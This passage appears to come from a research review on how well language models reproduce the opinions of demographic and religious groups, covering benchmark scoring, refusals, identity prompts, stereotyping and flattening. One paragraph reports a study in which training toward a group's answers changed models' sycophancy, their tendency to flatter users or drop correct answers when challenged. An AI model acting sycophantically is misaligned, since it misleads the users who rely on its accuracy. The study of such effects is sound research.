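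This account overlaps with the merging effect, because combining people who disagree makes a group's answers more evenly spread. However, a group's answers can be evenly spread without the group containing distinct subgroups. Political moderates are a named category rather than a residual one, yet they have the highest score of the five ideological groups with six of the nine models. A high score therefore does not prove that a group combines very different people.

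With ada, people who choose "nothing in particular" score about the same as Catholics and Protestants, and well above atheists. Mislabelling could also be part of the reason, since many of them name a religion a year later, which should pull the group's measured opinions towards those of Christians. But two groups with the same score can still hold different opinions, because they can differ from the model in different ways. The people who always choose "nothing in particular" may also have more in common with Catholics than with atheists.

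The low scores for "Other" race are the hardest to explain. Noise doesn't explain them, because Asian respondents have almost the same noise floor, 0.051, and score higher with all nine models, by up to 0.027. Suh and colleagues' model also did worse on this group after training, with a distance of 0.144, compared with 0.111 for Asian people. They suspect that people in the group come from such different backgrounds that a model can't infer their opinions from those of the four named racial groups.

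That guess is reasonable, but the results for "Other" religion count against it. That group is also diverse, has a similar noise floor and was absent from the training data, yet training closed 46% of its gap to the floor, compared with 28% for "Other" race. Diversity alone shouldn't lower a score in OpinionQA's default test either, because nobody tells the model which group to imitate. The opinions of people labeled "Other" race may really be further from the models' answers, or their answers may be more lopsided than those of other groups.

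The merging inequality compares a group with its own parts, not with other groups, so the low score doesn't contradict it. The inequality makes the score more worrying, because the subgroups' average can't be higher than the merged group's score. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.680 for "Other" race, so at least one subgroup, perhaps Native Americans or people of several races, must score 0.680 or less.

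Santurkar and colleagues publish no subgroup scores or error bars, so readers can't tell from their tables how much each effect contributes. But Pew releases individual answers, so researchers could split the "nothing in particular" group by attendance at religious services, score each part, and compare the average of those scores with the score for the whole group.

### When dropping refusals biases a score

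If a share r of a group refuses to answer, and researchers remove those people, the group's distribution changes by

measured − true = r · (people who answer − people who refuse)

Removing people who refuse to answer causes a large error only if many people refuse and their opinions differ from everyone else's. On OpinionQA's scale, the removal can't change the score by more than r, the share of people who refuse.

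People decline to answer the opinion questions about 1.5% of the time, so refusals could change the average score only slightly, by at most about 0.015, even if everyone who refused held the opposite view from everyone who answered. The error could be larger on a sensitive question that many people skip.

The models' own refusals are more common. Their share of the probability ranges from 1.75% for text-davinci-001 to 21% for AI21 Labs' j1-grande. Santurkar and colleagues describe all these rates as low, but 21% is fairly high. Since refusals don't count in the score, a model that often declines to answer can score as well as one that rarely does.

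Refusals to state an identity can distort the scores more, because they may come mostly from one small group. About 2% of American adults don't answer Pew's religion question. Around 40% say they are Protestant, so even if everyone who refused were Protestant, only about 5% of Protestants would be missing from their group. About 1% say they are Muslim, so if just a tenth of the people who refused were Muslim, about 17% of Muslims would be missing from theirs.

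Suppose that 20% of a religious minority hide their religion from pollsters, and that 30% of those who hide it trust the police, compared with 60% of those who state it. The true figure for the group is 54%, but the survey will show 60%. If both groups trusted the police equally, the survey would be right regardless of how many people hid their religion. Survey weights offer little protection because they balance the sample as a whole. If mostly young members of the minority hide their religion, those who state it will still be older on average than the whole minority.

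Researchers sometimes remove people who don't belong to any group the study scores. For example, Zhao and colleagues drop people who lean toward neither party, which doesn't bias the scores for Democrats or Republicans. Dropping people who refused to name their party might bias them, because some of those people may be Democrats or Republicans.

A benchmark can avoid the problem for opinion questions by counting a non-answer as an answer. Some questions in GlobalOpinionQA include options such as "Don't know", which are easy to add because the benchmark's distance measure ignores the order of the options. This slightly changes what the score measures, because a model then loses points if it takes a position more often than the public does.

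## What models do when given an identity label

Steering adds a second error to the one in the group labels. The benchmark prompts a model to answer as a Catholic, then scores how closely its answers match those of everyone who ticked "Roman Catholic", devout or not. The prompt gives only the label, which the model may associate with church teaching, devout parishioners or characters in films. A low steered score can therefore mean that the model's answers reflect Catholics' views poorly, or that they accurately reflect the views of different Catholics from those in the survey.

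Suppose that 40% of the people who choose a religious label practise the religion, and 80% of these oppose some policy. Of those who don't practise, 30% oppose it, so the whole group is evenly split. A model that assigns 80% probability to "oppose" matches the practising members exactly but scores 0.70, while a model with no information about the religion would score 1 by assigning 50% to each answer.

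### The Russia question

One question in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians and a similar share of Americans call it morally unacceptable, while 42.1% of Russians call it acceptable. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model the question without naming a country, it put 0.8% of its probability on "morally unacceptable" and 67.3% on "depends on the situation". When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, it put 73.9% on "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% on "morally acceptable".

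The model's written explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality, which prohibits sex outside marriage. This describes church teaching accurately, but not Russians. If the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, which it may not, the model treated Russians as Orthodox and Orthodox people as following the church's official rules. The first step leaves out a Muslim in Kazan, and the second leaves out a Russian who is Orthodox mainly by family background.

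On this question, steering mostly replaced one error with another. At least 40% of the model's default answers would have to change to match Russian opinion, compared with about 43% or more of its steered answers. Across the whole benchmark, however, naming a country moved the model's answers towards that country's, so a decent average can hide a stereotype on a particular question.

### Misportrayal

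A model might get a group wrong because it repeats what outsiders think of the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States through the online research platform Prolific. The study covered 16 identities: three races, three genders, four combinations of race and gender, three generations and three categories of disability. Some participants answered as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. For example, a White person would answer as a Black person.

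GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, all models from 2023, answered in the same roles. The nine questions required free-text answers, and the team collected 100 per group from each source. One question asked what it is like to be, for example, a woman in American society today. Others asked for views on political topics such as immigration, or whether a message was offensive.

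The team then checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of real members or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures, based on shared words, similar meaning and position on a five-point scale. The table shows how often the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations, across all combinations of model and measure.

| Identity in the prompt | "What is it like to be...?" | Two political questions |
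|---|---|---|
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |

On the political questions, the models also resembled outsiders in 27 of 48 comparisons for Generation Z and 26 of 48 for women. This effect did not appear when the models judged whether messages were offensive. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which a blind person has little reason to bring up when giving their views on immigration.

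Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. A text that mentions "a blind person" may well have been written by someone who isn't blind. This would also explain the result for White people, who seldom mention their own race, so much of the text about being White comes from others. The study did not test religion, but the same reasoning suggests a problem with religious labels, since believers, critics, journalists and novelists all write about Muslims and Mormons.

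The counts are weaker evidence than they seem. The six measures describe the same answers, so the 18 results out of 24 are not independent. For many of the identities, members and outsiders also gave similar answers, so it may matter little in practice which group a model's answers are closer to. The pattern for non-binary people and people with impaired vision is still hard to dismiss, because it appears with both kinds of question.

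### Flattening

All four models also gave less varied answers than people did on every question, by nearly all of the four measures of variety. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only about three of the five positions on the scale. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns. One real participant used both "he" and "they", a detail missing from the models' answers.

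Flattening directly lowers an alignment score, because OpinionQA compares whole distributions. Misportrayal lowers the score only if the outsider's version of a person would choose different answers from the real person. A model could therefore write about blind people in a way they find absurd and still score well on multiple-choice questions about immigration.

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the way models learn to predict text, which rewards the likelier continuation. This explanation is incomplete. If 70% of people write A in some situation and 30% write B, a model that gives A the probability p has an average training error of

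−0.7 · log p − 0.3 · log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 0.7, not 1, so learning from text should in principle preserve the minority's answer. The later tuning that turns a model into an assistant is a more likely cause, and Wang and colleagues suggest it for the two GPT models. Their study can't separate the two causes, because all four models had some tuning of this kind. But Grief-Albert and colleagues found that their assistant-tuned models did worse at emulation, and they recommend models with only their initial training for simulations that generate text.

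### Essentialism

Wang and colleagues also argue that, even if the models' answers were accurate, prompting a model with an identity assumes that the identity is what makes people's answers differ. Repeating this assumption often enough can encourage essentialism, the belief that groups have fixed, inborn characters. GPT-4 began its comment on a friend's post with "Hey girl!" when prompted as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when prompted as a White man.

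Some researchers use identity prompts only to get a wider range of ideas, for example when testing a product. Wang and colleagues compared these prompts with ones based on random character sketches, political leanings, personality types and star signs. All four models they tested could produce their widest range of answers without race, gender, age or disability in the prompt. Random character sketches usually produced the widest range.

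This is a good reason to avoid identity labels when the aim is variety. It is a weaker objection to a benchmark, which tests how well a model represents a particular group's opinions. A prompt with a star sign may produce varied answers, but it can't show how well the model represents Hindus. The argument does apply to how people read the results, since they may take a score for "Hindus" to mean that there is one Hindu way of answering.

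### Names, interviews and temperature

One of two remedies that Wang and colleagues tried was to replace labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because online text is more likely to carry its author's name than a statement of race. For Black men and women, this often brought the answers closer to those of real people in these groups, although it didn't work for Black men with Llama 2. The gains were less consistent for White men and women. The method doesn't help with non-binary people or people with impaired vision, because names don't indicate those identities, and the same would be true of agnostics.

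The second remedy was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less probable words. At 1.4, GPT-4 used more unusual word combinations than people did, but only because its text had become incoherent. On the other three measures, its answers were still less varied than people's.

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested prompt formats more systematically on five open models. They combined three ways of assigning a role ("You are...", "Think of..." or a short interview) with three ways of indicating race and gender (a name, a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman" or a list of categories). The interview contains only questions and answers about identity, unlike simulations that use long interviews with real people.

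Names and the interview format both made the models' self-descriptions less stereotyped. When OLMo 2 32B was prompted in English to "think of" a person with an explicit Hispanic label, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were not in English, but with the interview format all of them were. Across formats, the descriptions of non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern characters were the most stereotyped, and those of Middle Eastern characters often included words such as "faith" and "muslim".

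The gains on opinion questions were smaller. On 100 OpinionQA questions, Lutz and colleagues found that the best model, OLMo 2 7B, had an average distance of 0.14 from the real groups with most formats. Interviews with explicit labels reduced this to 0.12. Names left it at 0.14 however the role was assigned, so the case for using names rests on better self-descriptions, not better survey answers. Models can also misread names, as when one described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", meant to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris.

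### Exaggerated and missing differences

A model can fail to use an identity label even when it holds relevant information about the group. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) examined Mistral 7B, a small open model, using 169 groups defined by two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30. It compared how far apart each pair of groups is in Pew's surveys with how far apart the pair is in the model's internal representations. The correlation between the two distances was as high as 0.63 for age combined with party, but only 0.21 to 0.32 for race combined with religion.

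Despite this, replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's answers by less than 2% of their total error. In one example, younger and older people differed by 11 points in the survey, but the model's answers changed by 1.7 points. Predictions from a statistical model that used a single internal component were 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than Mistral's own answers. The other groups' average answer to the same question, which ignores who is answering, was closer still. The information inside the model was roughly right across hundreds of questions but wasn't much use for any single question.

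Many chat models instead exaggerate how closely people's opinions follow their politics. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation among simulated Americans. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% and up to 67%. The paper calls the result a caricature. A simulated conservative's answer about banks follows mostly from being conservative, rather than from the many reasons a real conservative may have for trusting or distrusting them.

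Religious and ethnic labels seem to behave differently from political ones. *Necessary for What?* (2026) gave models the demographic records of real survey respondents and found that the models preserved differences between groups in people's circumstances but shrank or reversed differences in their attitudes, most sharply for religious and ethnic groups. A model can therefore exaggerate the gap between Democrats and Republicans and miss the one between Catholics and Muslims, and a single average steering score would hide both errors.

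### Training towards a group

Training can make a model match a group's answers more closely than a prompt does. Zhao and colleagues tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on questions on which groups disagree. Without any adjustment, the models chose a group's most common answer 29.1% of the time. A one-line persona raised this only to 30.2%. Training on replies that argue for the group's answer raised it to 37.7%, and training the model to prefer those replies over others raised it to 40.6%.

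The training also changed the models' sycophancy, their tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The tests included factual questions where the user disputed the model's answer, and 200 posts by people other Reddit users had judged in the wrong. None of the tests mentioned the group, and the trained models' prompts contained no persona, so the changes must have come from the training.

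Three of the four models affirmed the Reddit posters more after training on Democrats' answers, and all four affirmed them less after training on Republicans'. But the versions trained on Democrats' answers abandoned fewer correct answers when a user challenged them, so the training did not simply make them more sycophantic. Zhao and colleagues caution that some of the change on the Reddit posts may reflect a group's moral views rather than sycophancy. A developer who trains a model to match survey answers may still change how it gives advice on unrelated subjects.

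### Religious and non-religious identities

In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models to invent people and state their religion. Each prompt gave only a race, gender or age, either as a label or through a name. The table shows the most common results for GPT-4o mini, with 50 invented people in each cell.

| Person | Explicit label | Name only |
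|---|---|---|
| White | 100% Christian | 80% Jewish, 4% Christian |
| Black | 100% Christian | 46% Muslim, 30% Christian |
| Asian | 98% Buddhist | 36% Christian, 30% Muslim, 20% Buddhist |
| Millennial | 100% unaffiliated | 60% Christian, 38% unaffiliated |
| Baby Boomer | 100% Christian | 86% Christian, 12% unaffiliated |

The paper's effect sizes imply that about 58% of real Millennials are Christian and 35% unaffiliated. Given an explicit label, the model described all Millennials as unaffiliated, the answer that sets them apart from older people, rather than Christian, the most common answer. Replacing the label with names brought the figures for Millennials close to reality, but evidently introduced a new stereotype by making most White people Jewish. That happened with all four models, so it may have more to do with the names the researchers chose than with any one model.

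Giving a model more detail about a person doesn't necessarily make it answer as that person would. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models the demographic and attitude answers of real participants and asked them to respond as those people. Participants rated their confidence in a religious or scientific belief, then rated it again after a trusted expert called the mechanism behind it "a mystery". The models started with about the same confidence in religious beliefs (5.08 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale) as the participants (5.39). The expert's remark lowered the participants' confidence by 0.61 points, but the models' hardly changed (−0.25 to +0.09). Confidence in scientific beliefs fell in both groups, by 1.13 points for the participants and 1.01 to 1.58 for the models.

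In another of Guan's experiments, participants from 24 countries found vague New Age statements more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader (4.34 versus 3.69). Models answering as 301 of these participants either favoured the spiritual leader or rated the two about equally. They separated spiritual and scientific authority more sharply than people do. A benchmark that asks each question once would miss the error in the experiment described earlier, because the models started with the right beliefs and erred only when revising them. Most participants in that earlier experiment were Christian Americans, so it shows little about other religions.

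Labels also matter when users apply them to themselves. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that a user had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another. They tried all 182 ordered pairs of 14 identities, including atheist and agnostic, and had GPT 5.4 rate how encouraging each reply was. On average, the models were more encouraging about joining Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism than about leaving them, and the reverse was true for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism.

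On average, models supported both becoming an atheist or agnostic and ceasing to be one, but they supported leaving more. The odds of support for joining were 17% lower for atheism than for Catholicism, and the odds of support for leaving were about twice as high. Results varied by model. Grok 4.20 strongly favoured atheism and agnosticism, while DeepSeek v3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro disfavoured them about as strongly.

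Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that unequal encouragement is not always bias, because some religions demand more of members or don't seek converts. The prompts also treat atheism as something a person joins, which is an odd way to describe someone who merely stopped believing. They give the model no way to distinguish a devout Catholic from a cultural one, though leaving the Church would mean different things to each.

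### Steering towards residual labels

OpinionQA never steered a model towards "nothing in particular" or "Other", so most of the evidence on residual labels is indirect. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), the model predicted the average opinion of political moderates more accurately than that of people further to the left or right. Like a residual label, "moderate" has few famous spokespeople. But the average opinion of a group in the middle is also easy to predict, since a cautious guess will usually be close to it.

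Even a clear non-religious label may make a model's answers only slightly more like those of the people it describes. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compared the answers of more than 1,000 atheists with those that two small models gave with and without a description of each person. On one of the paper's similarity measures, the description raised Llama 2 13B's score from 0.363 to 0.367 and Qwen3 4B's from 0.396 to 0.405. Random guessing scored 0.275.

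"Nothing in particular" is probably harder for a model to portray than "atheist". Few people introduce themselves as "nothing in particular" in writing, so a model has little text by members of the group to learn from. If it falls back on text about atheists, it will misrepresent a group made up mostly of believers. Researchers could test this by steering a model with each label and checking whether the two sets of answers differ as much as the real groups do.

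### Whether better models reduce the problem

Larger models are not reliably better at playing a member of a group. In tests by Lutz and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse on OpinionQA than random answers, while the much smaller OLMo 2 7B did best. Overconfidence seems to be the reason. Llama was good at identifying the majority's view, but in 88% of cases it put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option.

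The same problem persists in models from late 2026. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones, and GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme of the three. This may be partly because GPT-6.1 Sol answered all the questions for a person at once, which could make its answers more consistent with one another. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), 640 characters played by GPT-6 Sol answered four environmental questions. Their answers reversed 49 of the 92 differences between groups in the real survey and matched 42, even after the researchers adjusted the mix of characters to that of the survey.

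Newer models do much better when they estimate a group's answers than when they simulate its members. Imam gave models the national result and examined their predictions for 382 group differences from it that were too large to be sampling noise. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got the direction right for about 80% to 83% of them, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. They predicted no difference in 14% to 20% of cases, and when they predicted one, its direction was right 87% to 88% of the time. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* likewise found that asking for a group's distribution usually works better than simulating its members one by one.

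## How much identity labels help to predict opinions

A better model could fix the errors in steered answers only if the labels carry enough information about people's opinions. If being Catholic has little to do with a person's view of gun laws, no model can work out that view from the word "Catholic". The research suggests that labels are useful for describing groups but predict individuals' opinions poorly.

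### The case for fixed labels

Fixed labels make surveys comparable. Pew and the General Social Survey both record age, sex, race, education and party in similar categories, so a researcher can check whether a finding about Republicans in one survey holds in the other. If people described themselves in their own words, researchers would first have to sort the answers into themes, and two teams might sort them differently.

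The labels also resemble the categories in discrimination law. American law, for example, bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and checking whether a hiring model does so requires sorting applicants into such groups. The resemblance is weaker for small religions, which the law protects but surveys often count as "Other".

Pollsters also need labels to weight a sample so that it matches the population, although the United States has no official count of people by religion.

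The best argument for labels is that when a benchmark merges groups, errors about each group can cancel out in the total. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, one where 80% of people choose option A and one where 20% do. A model that reverses the two figures is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group, but nobody would notice without labels because the total is still the correct 50%.

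Real errors can be almost as lopsided. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models the age, sex, education, income, party and religion of 340 Americans and asked how each person had answered two questions about vaccines. On whether vaccines are safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was off by an average of 1.62 points on a five-point scale for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash were also less accurate for Republicans, which a developer who looked only at the overall error would miss.

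Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on representing diverse opinions and conclude that identity labels are most defensible as "tools for defining and auditing a reference population". They reject the assumption that each group has a standard viewpoint. This separates using a label to check how well a model represents a group from using it to guess what a member of that group thinks.

### SubPOP and training on group answers

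Some of the clearest evidence that labels help to predict opinions comes from SubPOP, the dataset that Suh and colleagues used to train Llama 2 and other models. It contains 3,229 questions from Pew surveys outside OpinionQA and the answers of the 22 groups in OpinionQA's steering test. During training, a model receives a question and a label, such as living in the South, and predicts how the group's answers are distributed. The training penalises it most for giving a low probability to an answer that many people in the group chose.

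The researchers then tested the models on about 500 OpinionQA questions. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the 22 groups, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Best prompt, no training | After training on SubPOP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

Predicting an even spread over the options gives a distance of 0.178, so prompting alone barely helped the two smaller Llama models. Training reduced the distances by 32% to 40%. (The paper's summary gives a maximum of 46%, which doesn't match these figures.) The improvement was similar on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. With Llama 2 7B, predictions improved for all 22 groups and for age groups that were missing from the training data.

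Suh and colleagues also checked whether the trained model was using the labels. They gave it one level of education in the prompt and compared its predictions with the real answers of people at other levels. The match got worse as the two levels got further apart, just as people with very different levels of education disagree more. The untrained model did not show this pattern. Training had covered only two of the six levels, so the model had learned something about education in general.

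This is good evidence that labels help predict group distributions, although they may not account for all of the improvement. The model probably also learned how Americans in general spread their answers over a pollster's options, which would improve its predictions for any group.

### Removing parts of Demographic Pluralism

*Demographic Pluralism* describes a method for estimating a country's opinions without training on survey answers. Wu is also its first author, so it is not independent support for the position he takes with Bodhwani.

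The method always uses age and gender, and for each question a model decides whether education, religion and ethnicity are also relevant. It combines these traits into groups, such as Belgian men of working age with a degree and no religion, and discards combinations that seem implausible. It then writes one to three viewpoints for each group. A model answers the survey question from each viewpoint, and the method averages the answers. On average, there are 32 groups and 88 viewpoints for each question in each country.

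The researchers removed the parts one at a time to find out which ones matter. They tested four small open models on GlobalOpinionQA and on VITAL, a subset of its questions about health and the environment. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance from real opinions, averaged here over the four models. A lower distance is better.

| Version | GlobalOpinionQA | VITAL |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.274 | 0.275 |
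| No demographic groups, several viewpoints | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| Groups with one viewpoint each | 0.357 | 0.314 |
| Same five traits for every question | 0.284 | 0.362 |

On GlobalOpinionQA, reducing each group to one viewpoint hurt performance the most. All four models did worse with one viewpoint per group than with several viewpoints and no groups. Labels were therefore harmful there when the method assumed that everyone with the same label thinks alike. This resembles the flattening in steered models. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) likewise found that simulated people given only a demographic description answered questions about retirement too uniformly.

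On VITAL, using the same five traits for every question hurts performance the most, and again all four models would have done better with no groups. Adding more labels evidently doesn't always help. Religion may matter for a question about vaccination but be a distraction in one about air pollution. The results also vary by model. For Mistral 7B on VITAL, one viewpoint per group worked better than the full method.

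Averaging several viewpoints also spreads out the answers, which can improve a score by itself. But the researchers also compared the estimates with survey data for each group where it existed. For Qwen2.5 7B, using several viewpoints reduced the average distance from the groups' survey answers by 30%, about as much as for whole countries. Group errors cancelling out therefore do not fully explain the better national figures.

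Weighting the groups by population gave slightly worse results than counting them all equally, because the method tended to be less accurate for larger groups. Correct weights are of limited use if a model's estimates for the groups are wrong.

### The ecological fallacy

Inferring a person's view from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B support a policy. The 20-point difference would matter to a politician or a pollster. But someone who guesses that every member of A supports the policy and every member of B opposes it will be wrong for 40% of people, compared with 50% on average for someone who guesses by tossing a coin.

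Statisticians often express this as the share of variation explained. For a yes/no question, the total variation is the share who say yes times the share who say no, which here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variation between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The label therefore explains 0.01/0.25, or 4%, of the variation in opinion, and the other 96% is within the groups.

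A label that explains little of the variation in opinions is a poor basis for guessing what an individual thinks, but it can still be useful for checking a model's scores by group. If a model reports 40% support in group A when actual support is 60%, it is wrong by 20 points and gets the group's majority view wrong.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, note that White annotators (people who label texts for researchers) may be more likely on average to call African-American English toxic, but that this doesn't make it true of every White annotator. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) makes a similar point with tweets about Brexit, where being Muslim or not did not determine whether a person saw a tweet as hateful towards Muslims. Only six people labelled those tweets, so the example illustrates the fallacy but doesn't show how common such disagreement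 is.

### How much of the variation labels explain

Group averages can differ clearly even when labels explain very little. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), 262 people rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments from 1 to 5. With other traits held equal, Black raters scored comments 0.29 points higher on average than White raters, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them almost half a point higher than those aged 25 to 29. A filter built from the ratings of young White people would probably let through comments that many others find offensive.

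Yet in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) found that all the demographic traits together explain only 2.9% of the variation in those ratings. They ran the same kind of regression on ten sets of ratings, allowing for some texts being more offensive or ironic than others. The table shows some of their results, with a presidential vote for comparison.

| What people judged or chose | What the researchers knew about them | Variation explained |
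|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% |
| Irony in social media posts | Demographics | 9.1% |
| Toxicity of social media posts | Demographics, attitudes and behaviour | 10.6% |
| US presidential vote in 2012 | Demographics, attitudes and behaviour | 71.9% |

The vote is much more predictable, but this doesn't show that demographics alone predict it, because the researchers also used people's attitudes to predict it. The regressions may understate the effect of demographics, since they add up the effects of separate traits and ignore combinations. For example, if being Catholic affected only older people's answers, the regressions would miss much of that effect.

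Survey questions about opinions, such as views on immigration, give results similar to those for comment ratings. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) used 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. Within a country, five demographic traits together typically correlated at 0.21 with people's answers, accounting for about 4% of the variation. This is close to the example with groups A and B.

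Models can fall well short of this modest level. Wang gave two small open models up to 20 facts about each respondent, and the models' answers had a typical correlation of at most 0.028 with the respondent's own. Part of the problem was the prompt, which showed most answer scales only as numbers. Describing both ends of the scale in words raised the correlation from 0.010 to 0.079 on a subset of 22 questions.

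Larger models can predict opinions better when identity labels contain more information about them, but improving a model can't recover information that the labels don't contain. On 21 American election-survey questions, one of the best models in Hu and Collier's study captured about 81% of the variation that a regression could explain. But when the regression explained less than 10% of the variation, the models often captured almost none of it.

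How much people disagree on a question may also matter. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) propose this in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* to explain the mixed results of earlier studies. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, a model's default may already be right, in which case a description of the person can only make the prediction worse. Hu and Collier found that descriptions helped most when people disagreed often but only slightly.

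### Predicting people a model has never seen

Training on individuals' answers doesn't remove the limit on how much identity labels help. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues trained a model on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people and gave it extra components for groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The model did no better with these groups than with groups assigned at random. For women, the accuracy score was 62.3 with real groups, 62.4 with random groups and 62.2 with no groups.

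The model in that test had already seen at least some of each person's earlier decisions, which left less for the labels to add. Labels might still help when the model has seen none of a person's decisions. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3 8B on five tasks, including rating politeness and offensiveness. When the model had seen a person's other ratings in training, adding their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but adding an ID number improved them much more. With new people, the demographic traits made almost no difference.

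The improvement for annotators the model had already seen came mainly from those with a unique combination of traits. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as surely as an ID number would. The model therefore learned how she rates texts but very little about Hispanic women in general.

In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) asked text-davinci-003 to predict the answers of 100 OpinionQA respondents on each of 15 topics. The model chose the right option 43% of the time with no information about the person, and 47% with identity labels (demographics, party and ideology). Using only eight of the person's own answers to related questions, it reached 52%, and adding the labels raised this to 54%. Labels therefore added four points on their own and two on top of the person's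 answers. The answers alone added nine points, which explains the interest in personas built from survey answers.

People's values also predict their demographic traits only weakly. In *ExpertIVS* (2026), a model tried to infer these traits from descriptions of people's values. Its average accuracy ranged from 39.5% in Kenya to 59.2% in the United Kingdom, and country was the easiest trait to identify.

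### Why averages are easier to predict

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain why a label can help with a group and seem useless for its members. They split each person's judgement of a text into three parts:

judgement = general view of the text + effect of the person's demographics + everything else about the person

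Demographics can't predict the last part, but it mostly averages out over many people. If σ² is the variance of that part and n is the number of people, the expected squared error in predicting their average is

error = the model's avoidable error + σ²/n

Suppose that the noise variance σ² is 0.24 and that demographic information reduces the avoidable error from 0.03 to 0.01. For one person, the total error falls from 0.27 to 0.25, or by 7%, which is easy to miss. For the average of 80 people, it falls from 0.033 to 0.013, or by 61%. The reduction is 0.02 in both cases, but it is a larger share of the group's error because averaging removes most of the noise.

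The formula fits the researchers' results on three sets of offensiveness ratings. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same text. Two people from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups. When the researchers gave models demographic information and told them to reason about it, accuracy for individuals hardly changed, but the squared error for the whole population's average fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

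Part of that drop probably comes from the test itself. A model given only the text has no basis for varying its answers from person to person, so its average tends to be close to 0% or 100%. Describing the people varies its answers and pulls the average towards the middle. On the simpler question of whether most people found a text offensive, the models' accuracy rose only from 0.673 to 0.690.

Country labels also help more with predicting averages than with predicting individuals. In the European study, adding the country's name to a person's age and gender raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but predictions for individuals stayed close to useless. Even for country averages, the average of the neighbouring countries was closer to the real answer than the models' predictions on 41 of the 42 questions.

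### When the two uses conflict

A change that improves predictions for individuals can make the predicted distribution for the group less accurate. Suppose five of ten people say yes and five say no. One model predicts five of each but gets only six people right. Another predicts yes for eight people, including all five who said it, and gets seven right. The second model predicts individuals better, but it predicts 80% support when the true figure is 50%.

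Huang and Lee found a case of this with real respondents, using a question about confidence in the federal government's oversight of vaccine safety. When they rewrote a casual prompt as a formal survey record, Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions agreed better with individuals' answers, but its overall distribution moved further from the real one. The distributions from GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash improved. The conflict was small and appeared for only one model on one question, so it doesn't show that the two measures usually diverge, but it is a good reason to test individual predictions and overall distributions separately.

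On present evidence, identity labels are suitable for auditing how well a model represents a group, if the group is large enough and the auditor also looks at differences within it. They are a poor basis for guessing what a particular person thinks. For example, a developer could reasonably compare a chatbot's answers with those of Muslims in a survey, but it would be a mistake to have the chatbot assume that a user who mentions going to a mosque shares the most common answer among those respondents.

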